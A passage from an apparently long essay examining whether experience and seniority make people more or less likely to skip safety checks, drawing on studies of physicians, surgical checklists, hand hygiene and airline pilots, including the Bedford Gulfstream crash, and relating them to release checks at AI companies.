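One possible reason is a cohort effect. Many of the older physicians in the earlier studies had probably retired by the time of the later ones, and those who replaced them had trained under more modern standards.

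Most studies in the earlier review also measured knowledge or adherence to standards, and only seven measured outcomes, while most in the later review measured outcomes such as deaths and complications. When Ajmi and Aase compared only the outcome studies, the difference between the reviews was smaller. The update is therefore not strong evidence that experienced physicians now follow guidelines any better. Of the 26 later studies of clinical effectiveness, a category that included following treatment guidelines, ten found better results with experience, ten found no association and six found worse results.

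The evidence in favour of experience was strongest for safety. Six of the eleven safety studies found better results for experienced physicians, five found no association, and none found better results for less experienced physicians. Four of the six favourable studies included only surgical patients. The most comprehensive study examined complications in childbirth. It found that the complication rate fell by 0.21% for each year of the physician's first decade after training, 0.11% a year in the second and 0.05% a year in the third.

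These better patient outcomes don't show that experienced surgeons are more careful about checks, because expertise and compliance both affect outcomes and an outcome study doesn't separate them. A skilled surgeon can have few complications while rushing through every time-out, and a trainee who follows every item can still cut the wrong vessel.

The study by Berk and colleagues is a little more relevant because reviewers looked for mistakes directly. They examined 829 emergency-room cases in which something had gone wrong or someone had raised a concern, and decided whether the physician had made an error in thinking. Emergency physicians with at least a year and a half of experience were about a third less likely to have made one. Because the cutoff was so low, this is mainly evidence that beginners make more mistakes. It does not show that a physician with twenty years of experience is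 safer than one with five.

Newer evidence is mixed. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies covering more than seven million patients. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, although the differences in operative mortality were inconsistent and often not significant. Only three studies looked outside surgery, and they found some evidence that patients of younger physicians were less likely to die. All 17 studies were observational, and the reviewers judged that seven had a severe or critical risk of bias.

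The older pattern still appears in reported practice, as opposed to outcomes. *Assessing Physicians’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Regarding Cervical Cancer Prevention*, a 2026 survey of 408 physicians in Lahore, found that those with one to five years of experience were the most likely to report good practice (65.0%), followed by those with five to ten years (61.6%). The survey adds only a little to the earlier evidence because physicians described their own behavior and it covered cancer prevention in one city.

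Experienced physicians who ignore guidelines may have good reasons. Ajmi and Aase cite an argument by Elstad and colleagues that physicians learn over the years to recognise types of patients. A physician may then depart from a guideline because it doesn't suit the patient, and a study that measures only adherence will count this good judgement as poor care. This is plausible for treatment decisions, but skipping a two-minute surgical checklist is much harder to defend, since confirming a patient's identity rarely does any harm.

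Several of the later studies also found large differences between individual physicians that neither age nor years in practice could explain. A hospital looking for its least reliable physicians would learn more by observing them than by checking their graduation dates.

### Low-hour and high-hour pilots

Aviation regulators have had to decide how much experience pilots need. After an airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, the United States Congress raised the minimum flying experience for new airline first officers to 1,500 hours. The crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic the same year, had many flying hours. Australia's Senate held an inquiry into whether the country needed a similar law.

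Todd and Thomas tested the assumption behind such rules using assessments from three airlines. Senior pilots called check captains had scored other pilots from 1 to 5 on normal flights and in simulator sessions that included emergencies. The researchers compared pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours to pilots with more, looking at how many in each group had exceeded the required standard by scoring 4 or 5.

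In this study, check captains at Airline A graded pilots on "checklist usage" during normal flights. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure, or in how well they followed standard operating procedures on normal flights or in the simulator.

The comparison could have missed a moderate difference in checklist use, such as low-hour pilots doing ten points worse, because the flight checks at Airline A included only 23 low-hour pilots, against 174 with more hours. On leadership, 94.8% of high-hour pilots exceeded the standard, compared with 78.3% of low-hour pilots, and even that 16.5-point gap narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for statistical significance.

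In the simulator at Airline B, 54.6% of high-hour pilots exceeded the standard on procedure, compared with only two of the 19 low-hour pilots (10.5%). On normal flights, the figures were 84.2% and 70%, but the low-hour group had only ten pilots, so one more high score would have raised its figure to 80%. At Airline C, where the groups were larger, high-hour and low-hour pilots did not differ significantly on procedures in either setting.

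Check captains might also have marked the groups differently. Todd and Thomas warn that assessors tend to give pilots the score they expect from someone of that rank or experience, so they may give an experienced pilot a 4 and a newcomer a 3 for the same performance. The marks at Airline B showed signs of this, as low-hour pilots' scores seemed to stop at 3. Because the study counted only scores of 4 and 5 as exceeding the standard, this habit alone could produce much of the gap.

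All the pilots also knew that someone was assessing them, so the scores may not match what either group does on an ordinary flight.

Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a large general advantage for experienced pilots. All the low-hour pilots eventually passed their checks. Their clearest weaknesses across the three airlines were in leadership and situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening around the aircraft). Pilots plausibly learn these skills by flying, while an airline can teach them to use a checklist before their first passenger flight.

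Any advantage from experience may also come early. Another comparison at Airline B looked at pilots who had been there for about five years. Those who had joined straight from training averaged about 4,000 hours, and those who had joined after long careers elsewhere averaged about 11,000. The former trainees tended to score slightly lower, but the two groups did not differ significantly on procedure. This fits the childbirth results, in which complications fell fastest in the first decade. It also fits a study of physicians in Hawaii, included in the 2005 review, in which those with six to fifteen years in practice followed standards best.

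Recent experience may matter more than total experience. In research on in-flight decisions summarised by Todd and Thomas, pilots who had flown more in the previous 90 days were more likely to choose the best option, and those recent hours predicted good choices better than total experience did. In a study of 356 heart specialists included in the 2021 review, Khatana and colleagues found lower mortality among patients of specialists who treated more cases, but no association between mortality and years since medical school. Neither study measured compliance. If the same pattern holds for pre-deployment checks, an AI company should give more weight to how many releases someone has checked in the past year than to how long they have worked in machine learning.

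### Who gets the hard cases, and who stays

A simple comparison by experience can give the wrong answer even if every record is accurate, because experienced people often do different work. Suppose a hospital follows 100 operations led by junior surgeons and 100 led by senior ones, and counts how often each group completes the whole checklist. The seniors take most of the emergencies, where there is less time for checks. These figures are invented:

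| | Routine operations | Emergencies | All operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 81 of 90 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 86 of 100 (86%) |
| Seniors | 38 of 40 (95%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

The seniors do better in both routine operations and emergencies, but they look 12 points worse overall. If the hospital gave the emergencies to juniors instead, the overall figures would exaggerate the seniors' advantage.

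Real studies have the same problem. In a study covered by the 2005 review, Willison and colleagues found that physicians over 50 were less likely to prescribe aspirin after a heart attack, but the difference disappeared after they adjusted for other characteristics of the patients, physicians and hospitals. In a study covered by the later review, Conway and colleagues examined nearly 67,000 emergency admissions and found that patients treated by physicians with more than 20 years of experience had lower death rates only if they were high-risk. A hospital that gave these physicians mostly low-risk patients would see little benefit from their experience.

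A senior researcher may get the model that behaved strangely in training, on the tightest deadline, while a junior colleague checks a minor update, which makes their compliance hard to compare. Adjusting for the type of case can fix this if researchers know which cases were harder. In the 2005 review, adjustment made little difference overall. Experienced physicians did worse in 71% of the studies that adjusted for patients' characteristics and in 74% of those that did not. But medical records may not show everything that made a case difficult, and an AI company's release records are likely to have the same limitation.

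People also leave, and those who stay may not be typical. Suppose a company hires twenty people, of whom ten always complete 95% of their checks and ten always complete 75%. Over the next ten years, managers push out eight of the less careful people, and two of the more careful ones leave. The remaining ten average 91%. If the company then hires twenty more people with the same mix as the original group, the newcomers will average 85%, six points below the veterans, even though no one's compliance has improved with experience.

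Departures can also make veterans look less compliant than new hires. If eight of the careful people leave because they are tired of arguing about deadlines, and only two of the careless ones leave, the remaining ten average 79%. That is six points below the company's new hires, even though nobody has become less careful over time.

The pilot comparison probably involves some selection of the first kind. Most of the high-hour pilots had flown elsewhere before joining a major airline, so they had already passed earlier checks and a hiring process. Pilots who failed either one were missing from the high-hour group, so any advantage that group showed may partly reflect their absence.

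Following the same people over time would solve part of this problem, because researchers could compare each person's later record with their earlier one. Choudhry and colleagues considered this the best design in principle but impractical for physicians, and they warned that medicine would change while researchers waited. An AI company could do it on a smaller scale if it recorded who carried out each release check and how difficult the check was, and kept the records of people who left.

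## Why experienced people leave out checks

Pilots who leave out a check usually know about it. Observers riding in the cockpit and investigators reading flight recorders have caught very experienced crews skipping checks they had known for years. Some of these pilots didn't notice the omission, while others had apparently decided that the check wasn't worth doing, and long practice could encourage both.

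### Answering without looking

In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with its pressurisation system in manual mode, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. The pilots missed this during their preflight procedures, the Before Start checklist and the After Takeoff checklist. The crew passed out from lack of oxygen as the aircraft climbed. It flew on autopilot until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

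*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) examines why checks sometimes fail to catch such mistakes. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from procedure that he could see, however small. The researchers estimated that pilots deviated in probably well under 1% of the chances they had to do so, but each flight had so many chances that Berman still recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight.

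| Area | What the pilots did | Times seen |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists | Used the list as instructions instead of as a second check | 48 |
| | Answered without looking properly | 43 |
| | Left out an item, or did it wrongly or only in part | 42 |
| | Started the list at a bad time | 31 |
| | Ran the list from memory | 17 |
| | Did not start the list | 13 |
| Monitoring | Missed a required callout or made it late | 211 |
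| | Did not verify a setting or a change | 113 |
| | Did not watch the aircraft's state or position | 67 |
| Operating procedures | Deviated in any of 15 other ways | 314 |

The most common checklist deviation was using a do-confirm list as a read-do list. In 48 cases, pilots did some or all of the items straight from the list, instead of doing them from memory first and then using the list to check. They lost the second check on those items and could also miss steps that were not on the list.

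In 43 cases, pilots gave the expected answer without looking properly. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes one captain who answered "Closed" to a question about the doors while looking down at his flight bag. The rear cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain looked straight at a switch and answered "On" when it was off. This may have been a case of "looking without seeing", in which people see what they expect to see.

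Practice can produce both mistakes. A pilot doing a check for the first time has to read the item, find the switch and see where it points. After thousands of repetitions, the pilot may answer automatically on hearing the question. The switch was in the right place on almost every earlier flight, so a quick glance seems to confirm what the pilot already believes. Dismukes and Berman note that a glance shorter than about 0.3 seconds is too brief to take in the information properly. A pilot may also clearly remember setting the switch when the memory is from a different flight a few hours earlier.

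Eye-tracking studies at NASA support part of this account. They found that pilots don't always look at what they are checking, and sometimes look without seeing, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Once people know a checklist by heart from practice, reading out every line also feels like slow, tedious work, especially when they are in a hurry. This may explain many of the 17 lists that pilots ran from memory.

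Dismukes and Berman describe their psychological explanations as somewhat speculative. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking, and no second observer checked his notes. The study also can't show that veterans leave out checks more often than beginners, because it included hardly any beginners. Pilots in their first year in a role and aircraft type made about as many deviations as the rest, but the airlines hired only people with substantial experience. Practice also didn't affect every crew equally. Berman saw two or fewer checklist deviations on each of 31 flights, and three to thirteen on each of the other 29.

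A pilot who answers a checklist item without looking has usually made a slip and doesn't know it. Anyone listening would think the crew had completed the checklist. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) counts 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight, and the checklist for that task did not catch the omission.

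### Skipping checks on purpose

The largest body of evidence on deliberate omissions comes from line operations safety audits (LOSA). In these audits, trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights and record threats, errors and departures from procedure without penalty to the crew. By 2013, a company called The LOSA Collaborative had gathered more than 20,000 observations at more than 70 airlines.

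*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results that James Klinect presented at a safety conference. Observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of flights. Common examples included running a checklist from memory, leaving out altitude callouts and continuing an approach that the rules required the crew to abandon.

Pilots often took these shortcuts to save time. Some openly discussed breaking a procedure while an observer sat behind them. They knew the observer would not report them, but their openness also suggests that they no longer saw the shortcut as something to hide. In Reason's terms, the shortcut had become a routine violation. Klinect uses the term "procedural drift" for the wider process of crews gradually moving away from written procedures.

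Klinect also reported that crews that intentionally deviated from procedures were two to three times more likely to make unintentional errors or to mismanage threats such as bad weather. Crews averaged 2.1 unintentional errors on flights with no intentional deviations, 3.9 on flights with one, and 7.5 on flights with two or more.

Running a checklist from memory could easily cause other mistakes. The crew loses a chance to notice a switch in the wrong position, and the wrong setting may lead to further errors. But these figures show only a correlation, which could arise in several other ways.

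Some crews may be less careful than others, and so take more shortcuts and also make more honest mistakes. Berman's flights give this idea some support. Crews who deviated more before takeoff also tended to deviate more afterwards. The correlation was 0.54, so the number of deviations before takeoff accounted for about 29% of the variation in the number afterwards.

The errors could also come first. A crew that makes a mistake during the descent may fall behind and skip callouts to catch up.

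Klinect found that crews faced about the same number of threats on average, however often they intentionally departed from procedure. This makes it less likely that difficult flights are the main reason shortcuts and errors occur together. It doesn't rule this out, because a violent thunderstorm and a complicated radio instruction each count as one threat.

The observers' method could also create part of the correlation. When pilots don't say they are going to break a rule, observers have to infer their intent. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, observers code those misses as one intentional departure. A forgetful crew could therefore be counted as noncompliant without having decided to skip anything, and forgetful crews probably make more errors of other kinds too. Klinect accepted that the method was imperfect.

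An airline could test whether deliberately skipping checks causes other errors by persuading randomly chosen crews to stop skipping and seeing whether their other errors fell. Until someone does this, deliberate skipping is better treated as a warning sign than as a proven cause. A manager can still act on it, for example by observing more flights by crews that skip checks.

### What a harmless omission teaches

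Skipping a check usually has no visible consequence. Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the 60 flights they studied, and 460 of them (89%) had no visible consequence. Pilots didn't often hear about their deviations from anyone else either. Across all 60 flights, someone caught and corrected only 14% of the checklist deviations.

Even quite serious departures from procedure often end well. In the audits that Werfelman describes, 4% of flights had an unstable approach, with the aircraft too fast, too slow or off its proper path close to the ground. Crews abandoned the landing in only 3% of these cases. They landed uneventfully in 87%, and too long, too short or well off the centreline in 10%. Crews who continued therefore landed uneventfully about nine times in ten, which could easily persuade them that continuing was safe.

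A simple calculation shows how far such experience can mislead. Suppose that leaving out a particular check causes harm once in every 1,000 omissions, and that each omission carries the same independent risk. The chance that someone can leave it out 200 times without harm is:

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

About 82% of people who skip the check 200 times will never see it cause harm. They may conclude that the check is pointless, but 200 harmless omissions are weaker evidence than they seem. To see how large the risk could be, find the risk *p* at which a run of 200 harmless omissions would happen only 5% of the time:

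(1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.015

With 95% confidence, the person can say only that the risk is below about 1.5% per omission, which is 15 times the true risk in this example. Lowering that limit to the true risk of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 omissions without harm.

If 100 pilots each skip the check 200 times, they make 20,000 omissions, which cause harm about 20 times. An airline that collected all their records could see the danger, but about 82 of the pilots could truthfully say that skipping the check had never hurt anyone on their flights.

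A veteran has 200 personal examples that seem to contradict a checklist rule, while a newcomer has none and may follow the rule because there is nothing else to go on.

The problem is worse where people have fewer chances to learn. If a researcher at an AI company has skipped a test in ten releases without harm, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 26% on the risk of harm per release. The risk may also vary between releases, and ten minor updates are weak evidence about the next model if it has much more dangerous abilities.

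Whole organisations can make the same mistake. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, but those shuttles had come home safely. Engineers and managers had not originally expected any such damage. Over time, they came to treat it as acceptable and no longer saw it as a departure from the standard.

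### The crash at Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with its controls locked. It ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had forgotten to release the gust lock, which stops the wind from moving the control surfaces of a parked aircraft. They had also skipped the flight-control check, which would have revealed the problem immediately because it requires a pilot to move each control as far as it will go in both directions.

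The crew was very experienced. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilot in command, aged 45, had reported 11,250 flying hours. The other pilot, aged 61, was the operator's chief pilot and had about 18,500 hours. Both had flown this aircraft for about seven years and had completed refresher training the previous September.

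A recorder on board held data from 176 takeoffs over nine months, including the last one. The same two pilots had flown them all.

| Flight-control check before takeoff | Number of takeoffs |
|---|---|
| Complete: all three main controls moved fully | 2 |
| Partial: one or two of the three moved fully | 16 |
| Neither | 158 |

The pilot in command knew about the check. A contract pilot who had flown with him several years earlier told investigators that the pilot in command had done the full check before each of their flights, although he had not worked through a written checklist item by item.

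The NTSB concluded that the crew's omission was intentional and habitual. Both pilots were dead, so investigators had little direct evidence of their motives. They thought it likely that the pilots had decided at some point to skip the check, and that this had then become their accepted practice. No one knows whether the pilots consciously decided to skip it again that night. A violation can become a habit that people no longer think about, which makes it hard to distinguish from a slip.

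The crew had no reason to reconsider after their earlier flights. They had not done a complete check on 173 of the previous 175, but the elevators had moved normally during every takeoff run, so a check for locked controls would have found nothing. By the earlier calculation, the risk per omission could still have been as high as 1.7%.

The NTSB, drawing on Degani and Wiener's work, notes that flight crews who repeat a check for years without finding a problem may come to think it matters less. Someone who has done a check 5,000 times and found nothing may therefore be more tempted to skip it than someone who has done it five times.

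The two pilots also had nobody to interrupt the habit. They had flown together for 84.5% of the aircraft's hours in 2013 and all of them in 2014, and no outside pilot had flown it in more than a year. The operator had passed two safety audits, but the auditor in 2012 had not watched a flight. The chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that pilots followed company procedures, was one of the two pilots.

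The NTSB thought that two pilots who fly only with each other might be especially prone to drift from standard procedures. Their habits can change in parallel without either of them noticing. Pilots at a large airline constantly fly with people they have just met, so they need standard procedures to work together.

This explanation is plausible but rests on one crew, and Dismukes and Berman's results seem to conflict with it. Pilots on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for pilots who had already spent at least a day together. Both findings could be right, since a few days together may help two pilots coordinate, while several years with no other partner may let them settle into the same bad habits.

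The pilots' habit was only part of the cause. Gulfstream had designed a mechanism to stop the throttles from moving more than 6 degrees while the gust lock was on, but tests after the crash showed that they could move three to four times as far. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the mechanism after reviewing engineering drawings, without a functional test. The pilots could still have stopped on the paved surface if they had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds of realising that the controls were locked.

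The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2015) wrote that accidents involving deliberate noncompliance would not have occurred if the crews had always followed procedure. That is probably true of the Bedford accident, but the NTSB judged that a properly working throttle mechanism would most likely have prevented it too. Relying on a check that people can skip is risky when a machine could make the mistake impossible.

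The NTSB suspected that the Bedford pilots were not unusual, but it could find no data on how often business crews did the flight-control check, so it asked NBAA to study flight recordings from other operators. NBAA published the results in *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) and called for a renewed emphasis on complying with these checks. This suggests that NBAA did not think the problem was confined to one crew, although a trade association might well make such an appeal after any fatal accident.

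Airline crews have had similar habits. The NTSB cites an observation by Degani and Wiener that two of six crews on one type of wide-body aircraft did not perform all of their checklists during a flight. The NTSB also reviewed major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In six of the ten that happened during takeoff, a crew had not started a checklist or had done it inadequately.

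### When experts are right to depart from a rule

A serious objection to treating every skipped check as a failure is that rules can't anticipate every situation, and part of being an expert is knowing when a rule doesn't fit. The safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys distinguish two models of safety rules. In one, specialists work out the safe way to do a job in advance, and everyone else should follow it. In the other, written rules are always incomplete, and skilled people have to adapt them to the circumstances.

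Some of Berman's observations support the case for adapting. The airlines required the monitoring pilot to announce when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. Pilots missed this callout or made it late on 137 occasions, roughly a third of the time by Dismukes and Berman's estimate. If an air traffic controller is speaking then, it makes sense to listen to the controller first. When so many competent pilots miss a callout, the airline should ask whether the rule is realistic. The researchers suggested studying whether to revise it.

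Werfelman recounts a case that is harder to defend. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots on their approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, and they set a speed of 126 knots. A stable approach is a good aim, but the captain never told the controller, who was also directing other traffic and could have gone on planning around the wrong speed. The captain could have radioed to ask for a lower speed.

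An expert has good reason to depart from a rule when following it would interfere with something more urgent, or when another precaution already covers the danger. People who rely on the rule need to know about the departure, because even a sensible one can endanger them if they assume the rule was followed.

Expert judgement also depends on feedback. Pilots find out at once when they handle the controls badly, perhaps through a bounced landing, so thousands of hours can teach them a great deal about handling. But they usually get no feedback when they skip a verification, as Dismukes and Berman point out. A veteran with excellent judgement about flying may therefore have poor judgement about which checks are safe to leave out.

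By these standards, the Bedford crew had no good reason to skip the flight-control check. Nothing suggests that they had a more urgent task. In the 11 minutes between the passengers boarding and the aircraft reaching the runway, the cockpit recorder picked up little conversation and no mention of any checklist. The pilots had taken no other precaution that reliably guarded against the danger. However skilled they were, they could find out whether the controls were free only by moving them or looking at the lock.

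Checks at an AI company can also be unnecessary in a particular case. A senior researcher may be right that a full biology evaluation would add nothing when a release hardly changes the model. The EU's Code of Practice already makes a similar exception for outside evaluation. Colleagues can examine and reject her reasons if she argues for an exemption before the release, but not if she quietly leaves the evaluation out. Her reasons may be just as good in that case, but a release that goes well won't show that she was right.

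## What rank does to a team's use of checklists

When a senior surgeon skips a check, she outranks most of the people who see it. They may copy her, give up on a checklist she obviously dislikes, or want to object but decide not to. Rank can therefore change how a whole team uses a checklist, even if it doesn't affect how carefully the senior person works.

Rank is hard to study separately from experience because people usually gain both together. Studies of teams partly avoid this problem because they can compare two groups of juniors, those who worked beside a senior person who followed the checklist and those who worked beside one who didn't.

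### Whether juniors copy their seniors

Most of the research on leading by example concerns hand washing. Hospitals require it many times a day, and an observer can easily see whether someone has done it, though it isn't a checklist.

Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on Hand Hygiene*, watched staff at a Chicago hospital before and after it moved to a new building with a sink in every patient's room. Observers followed staff into the rooms and recorded 721 occasions that called for handwashing, such as after touching a patient or taking off gloves. Staff washed their hands 53% of the time in the old building and 23% in the new one, so extra sinks alone did not solve the problem.

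The researchers also ranked the staff, from attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) down to housekeepers and porters. Their abstract gives an odds ratio of 0.2 for staff in a room with a higher-ranking person or a peer who did not wash. That wording mixes rank with ordinary peer pressure, but the detailed results separate them. This table compares each group with staff who entered a room alone, after adjusting for differences such as glove use:

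| Who else was in the room | Odds ratio for washing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A peer who washed | 1.1 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| A higher-ranking person who washed | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| A peer who did not wash | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| A higher-ranking person who did not wash | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The odds ratio of 0.2 applies only to higher-ranking people. Before adjustment, staff washed their hands on 12 of 89 occasions (13%) when a higher-ranking person in the room had not washed theirs, and on 246 of the other 632 occasions (39%).

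A peer's bad example was also associated with less hand washing, so some of what looks like deference to rank may be imitation. The two confidence intervals overlap too much to tell whether a superior's bad example has a stronger effect than a peer's. Good examples from superiors or peers made no detectable difference.

Lankford and colleagues mention time pressure as a possible explanation besides copying. A doctor and a nurse who are both in a hurry may both skip washing without either influencing the other. The researchers also kept staff anonymous, so they could not tell how often the same people appeared in their figures.

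*The Impact of Role Models on Hand Hygiene Compliance* (Dombecki, Shah and colleagues, 2015) looked at groups of staff who had to clean their hands at the same moment. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the study covered nearly 3,000 opportunities to clean hands in four units of one hospital. Group members complied 71% of the time when their leader did and 29% when their leader did not.

Having a leader present did not by itself raise compliance. Groups with a leader complied 53% of the time, compared with 57% for groups without one and 49% for people on their own. Compliance was 14 percentage points higher in groups with a compliant leader than in leaderless groups, and 28 points lower in groups with a non-compliant leader. As in Chicago, a leader's bad example seems to have more effect than a good one, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

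The first person through the door could also influence the others, whatever that person's rank. Relias Media's *Hand Hygiene Exemplars* describes a study of medical teams that considered both rank and order. Other team members were more likely to clean their hands if the first person to enter or leave the room had done so. Average compliance was also 74% when the attending physician cleaned their hands and 51% when the physician did not, and this link held regardless of who went first.

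The evidence from South Korea covers a longer period but is less direct. Shim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Does Physician Leadership Influence Followers' Hand Hygiene Compliance?*, used three and a half years of observations at a hospital in Seoul. In departments where specialists washed their hands more often, residents (doctors still training in a specialty) did too. The correlation was 0.68, so specialists' compliance accounted for about 46% of the variation between departments in residents' compliance.

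That figure compares departmental averages rather than people in the same room. Surgical departments had lower compliance than medical ones, and everyone in a department may follow the same local norm. The link persisted after the researchers adjusted for department type and the residents' sex, but they accept that peer pressure or social norms could partly explain it.

An experiment in which hospitals changed the example that staff see and measured the effect would be more convincing, but few seem to have tried this. *Understanding hand hygiene behaviour in the intensive care unit to inform interventions* cites a systematic review that found no programmes using this approach. Infection Control Today does report one randomised trial of educational programmes, at an Indonesian hospital with limited resources. Compliance improved in two of the three departments that received them, and training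 role models had the most impact. This is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence because the trial covered so few departments.

### Senior doctors who support or resist the checklist

A senior person can also decide whether a team uses a checklist at all. Even where the surgical checklist is compulsory, as in England, someone in each operating theatre has to stop the team and start reading. In *A qualitative evaluation of the barriers and facilitators toward implementation*, Russ, Sevdalis and Moorthy (2015) report on 119 interviews with theatre staff at ten hospitals over a year. They found that resistance from senior clinicians was the most common barrier to implementing the checklist. Strong leadership, particularly from senior doctors, was one of the things that helped.

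Some resistance to checklists is unrelated to rank. Most of the different barriers in the English study concerned the checklist itself, such as flaws that staff saw in its design, and some hospitals introduced it so abruptly that it just appeared in the operating theatre one day. A consultant who objects to a badly introduced checklist may be right, but a nurse with the same objection usually can't stop the whole team from using it.

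Munthali, Pittalis and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and enablers to utilisation of the WHO surgical safety checklist*, report from interviews at Zambia's largest hospital that some senior staff had missed the original training. One interviewee said some surgeons had refused to attend because the trainer was a nurse, whom they considered junior. Those who stayed away never fully understood what the checklist was for and saw it as an imposition.

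Junior staff often suggested using the checklist. Some surgeons ignored them, and some staff were told they "want to waste time". After a few such responses, juniors became reluctant to suggest the checklist for the next patient. One member of the support staff said the experience had damaged their confidence and that people had forgotten much of how to use the checklist.

Munthali and colleagues interviewed only 16 people, and the lead author, a theatre nurse by training, did all the interviews. Nurses may have found it easier to criticise surgeons to her. But senior surgeons who supported the checklist described the same behavior among their peers. Interviewees also blamed staff shortages, missing equipment and late starts, which can make a team skip a checklist whatever its hierarchy.

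Hierarchy doesn't always stop a checklist from working. For *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (2013), Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods spent 112 hours observing operating theatres at two British hospitals and one in a low-income African country, and interviewed 39 staff. Surgeons' attitudes strongly influenced their teams at all three hospitals.

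British surgical teams used the checklist in every operation the researchers watched, though a theatre practitioner at one hospital remembered two occasions when a surgeon had refused to do it and walked away. Managers audited its use and could discipline staff who refused. Senior surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses also championed it, and juniors could call on them if someone gave them trouble.

At the African hospital, nurses usually filled in the form without speaking to the team. They always ticked the box for team introductions, although no team ever did them. One nurse recorded that a specimen was correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient.

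The African hospital's nurses were often women and younger than the surgeons, who were all men. Staff believed they could lose their careers, or worse, for challenging someone in authority, and nobody faced consequences for skipping the checklist. A nurse therefore had good reason to tick the box for a check that hadn't been done rather than confront a surgeon.

This comparison can't show how much of the difference came from rank. The African hospital also lacked basic equipment, had some staff working shifts of up to 36 hours, and had used the checklist for one year instead of two. But the British hospitals show that a checklist can stay in use under a strong hierarchy if some senior staff support it.

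### Who should lead the checklist

In most hospitals, a nurse runs the checklist, although the surgeon has to provide much of the information. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Tan, Ngwayi et al., 2021) examined whether this matters, using observations of 860 operations at five Chinese hospitals. Nurses always led the time-out at two of the hospitals, and anaesthetists usually led it at the other three.

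Under the World Health Organization's guidelines, the surgeon should supply three items in the time-out: the critical steps, the length of the operation and the expected blood loss. Nurses should answer for sterility and equipment. Across all five hospitals, teams covered 52% of the surgeons' items and 92% of the nurses' items. The results for each hospital were very different:

| Hospital and usual leader | Critical steps | Length | Blood loss | Sterility | Equipment |
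|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nurse | 22.5% | 25% | 23.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| E: nurse | 10% | 11% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| B: anaesthetist | 25% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| C: anaesthetist | 62% | 79% | 80.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| D: anaesthetist | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hospital D is a special case because its inspectors could fine staff who neglected the checklist. At the other hospitals, teams covered about 17% of the surgeons' items when nurses led and 70% when anaesthetists led.

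Tan and colleagues suggest that nurses have lower status in Chinese hospitals and may be unwilling to interrupt a surgeon. That fits the first three columns of the table, but the last two are harder to explain by rank. Again leaving out Hospital D, teams covered nearly 100% of the nurses' items when nurses led, but 73% when anaesthetists led. If higher rank alone made someone a better leader, teams led by anaesthetists should have covered at least as many of these items.

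People may instead ask mainly about what they know and need. An anaesthetist has to plan for heavy bleeding, while a nurse has to know that the instruments are sterile. Each side had only two hospitals, so other differences between the hospitals could also explain either gap.

At Hospital E, observers recorded every surgeon stopping work and taking part in the time-out, yet teams covered the surgeons' items least often of any hospital. At Hospital C, only 2% of surgeons stopped work, but teams covered most of those items. Surgeons' inattention therefore doesn't explain the missed items well. The results suggest that the leaders at Hospital E often didn't ask the surgeon for the information.

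Surgeons almost never led time-outs in the study. The exception was Hospital D, where they led 21%, but teams there covered nearly everything anyway, so the study doesn't show that surgeons should lead. A surgeon has the authority to make everyone stop, but a surgeon who leads is also in charge of checking their own work, which is the work that most needs checking. An anaesthetist may be a good compromise, as long as a nurse still asks about sterility and equipment.

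Tan and colleagues describe another Chinese programme that tried to have nurses lead the checklist. That failed, and in the final version the organisers gave the job to anaesthetists, who they thought showed stronger leadership.

A junior programme manager who runs an AI company's release checklist can easily confirm that a test took place, but may hesitate to ask the head of research whether it was thorough enough.

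The written record would not have revealed the problem in China, because staff signed off all 860 checklists as fully complete, including those at Hospital E.

### Why juniors stay quiet

Most hospital staff say they can object when something is wrong. When Tan and colleagues surveyed 846 surgeons, anaesthetists and theatre nurses across China, only 12% agreed that it was difficult to speak up about a problem with a patient's care. But surveys record what people think they would do, and only a quarter of the respondents were nurses.

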